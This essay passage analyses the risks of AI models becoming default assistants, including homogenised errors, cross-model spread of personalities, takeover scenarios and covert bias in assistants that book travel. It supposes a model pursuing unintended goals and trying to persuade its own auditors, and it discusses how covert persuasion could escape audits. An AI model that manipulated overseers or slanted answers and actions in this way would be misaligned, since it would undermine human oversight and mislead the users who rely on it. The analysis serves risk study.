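Training could also leave the model with goals that its developers didn't intend, and the model might pursue them through its answers. Every copy would share those goals, so millions of conversations could push users in the same direction without any coordination. Default placement would give such a model many users on its first day, along with whatever access to mail and files its predecessor had. But only the company can make the model the default, and it would do so after tests that may or may not reveal the unintended goals.

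A default assistant's influence on the people who audit AI models may be a bigger worry than its effect on average public opinion, because changing the minds of twenty auditors could matter more than moving the public by a point. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a model with bad aims could try to persuade its auditors. An assistant built into the office software of an AI company or a regulator would reach them every working day.

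AI can also influence society without anyone intending it, when very many people get similar answers. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which AI-written history summaries shifted readers' opinions even though the facts were accurate and the questions neutral. AI suggestions led Indian participants to write in a more Western style in a 118-person experiment, which the US National Science Foundation's archive lists beside *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found systematic changes in how readers perceive the writer and the writer's views.

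Researchers at the University of Southern California worry that a small number of AI systems could narrow the range of ideas people encounter and pass on, according to USC Dornsife. One company's AI output can also influence other companies' models. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in training data. Later models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1, could behave similarly after a few lines of prompting.

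Default placement probably adds most to this unplanned kind of influence. Suppose a model wrongly tells parents that a medicine is safe for infants. If parents are split evenly among ten assistants with different models, the mistake reaches a tenth of those who ask, and a second assistant may expose it. If all ten use the same model, the mistake reaches everyone who asks, and checking with another assistant doesn't help. A very popular standalone chatbot creates the same problem, but defaults can hide it when products with different names share a supplier.

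### Objections and replies

A superintelligent system, far better than people at almost all mental work, might not need a default position to gain influence over society. Hadshar describes a possible "overwhelming cognitive advantage", in which a group with such AI persuades others to hand over power or quickly builds a secret military force. Hadshar calls this route even more like science fiction than a military coup by AI. If it is possible, default positions would matter little in the end. They would matter more for systems that are much better than today's but still need people to listen to them, and nobody knows how long AI would remain at that stage.

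The best systems may also never reach default users. In Hadshar's scenario, people with the right connections use the most advanced AI while most citizens get limited versions. Cost is another obstacle, since a company with a billion users who pay nothing has good reason to give them a cheap model. Google, for example, moved the Gemini app's free users to its lightest model in October 2026. This weakens the argument that default positions would give the newest models influence, but it doesn't weaken the argument for later models, because cheap models improve too.

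Owners can withdraw a faulty model. OpenAI took about a day to restore the old GPT-4o, though Apple would need much longer to replace Google's technology. But an owner will withdraw a model only if it notices the fault and wants to fix it, and a company that intended a slant would leave it in place. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion still has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so outsiders can audit it by sending the same questions repeatedly and watching for changes. Such audits work less well when an assistant bases its answers on each user's private mail.

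Another objection is that people trust an assistant they chose more than one that came with the phone, so presets should persuade less. The evidence that trust increases persuasion is weak. In the eight-week experiment, the covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the platform and 0.021 among those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the ranked-choice voting experiment, people with more prior trust in AI were less affected by biased content. The writing assistants shifted opinions even among people who rejected every suggestion. Trust may matter much more for advice that people ask for than for words that appear while they type.

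Assistants that act for people may influence society more than assistants that persuade them. Suppose an assistant books travel for 10 million people who each spend $500 a year, and a slight preference for one hotel chain redirects 2% of the money. The chain gains $100 million a year without changing any customer's mind. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of delegation because people steer an economy, without thinking about it, through purchases and other everyday choices.

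The objection supports the inheritance argument more than it undermines it, because defaults have their clearest advantage in permission to act. The companies that control phone operating systems decide which assistants can operate other apps. A large bias would be hard to hide, since customers can still see the bill and hotels can complain about lost bookings. But a 2% preference, spread over thousands of hotels and justified each time by a plausible reason, would be much harder to prove.
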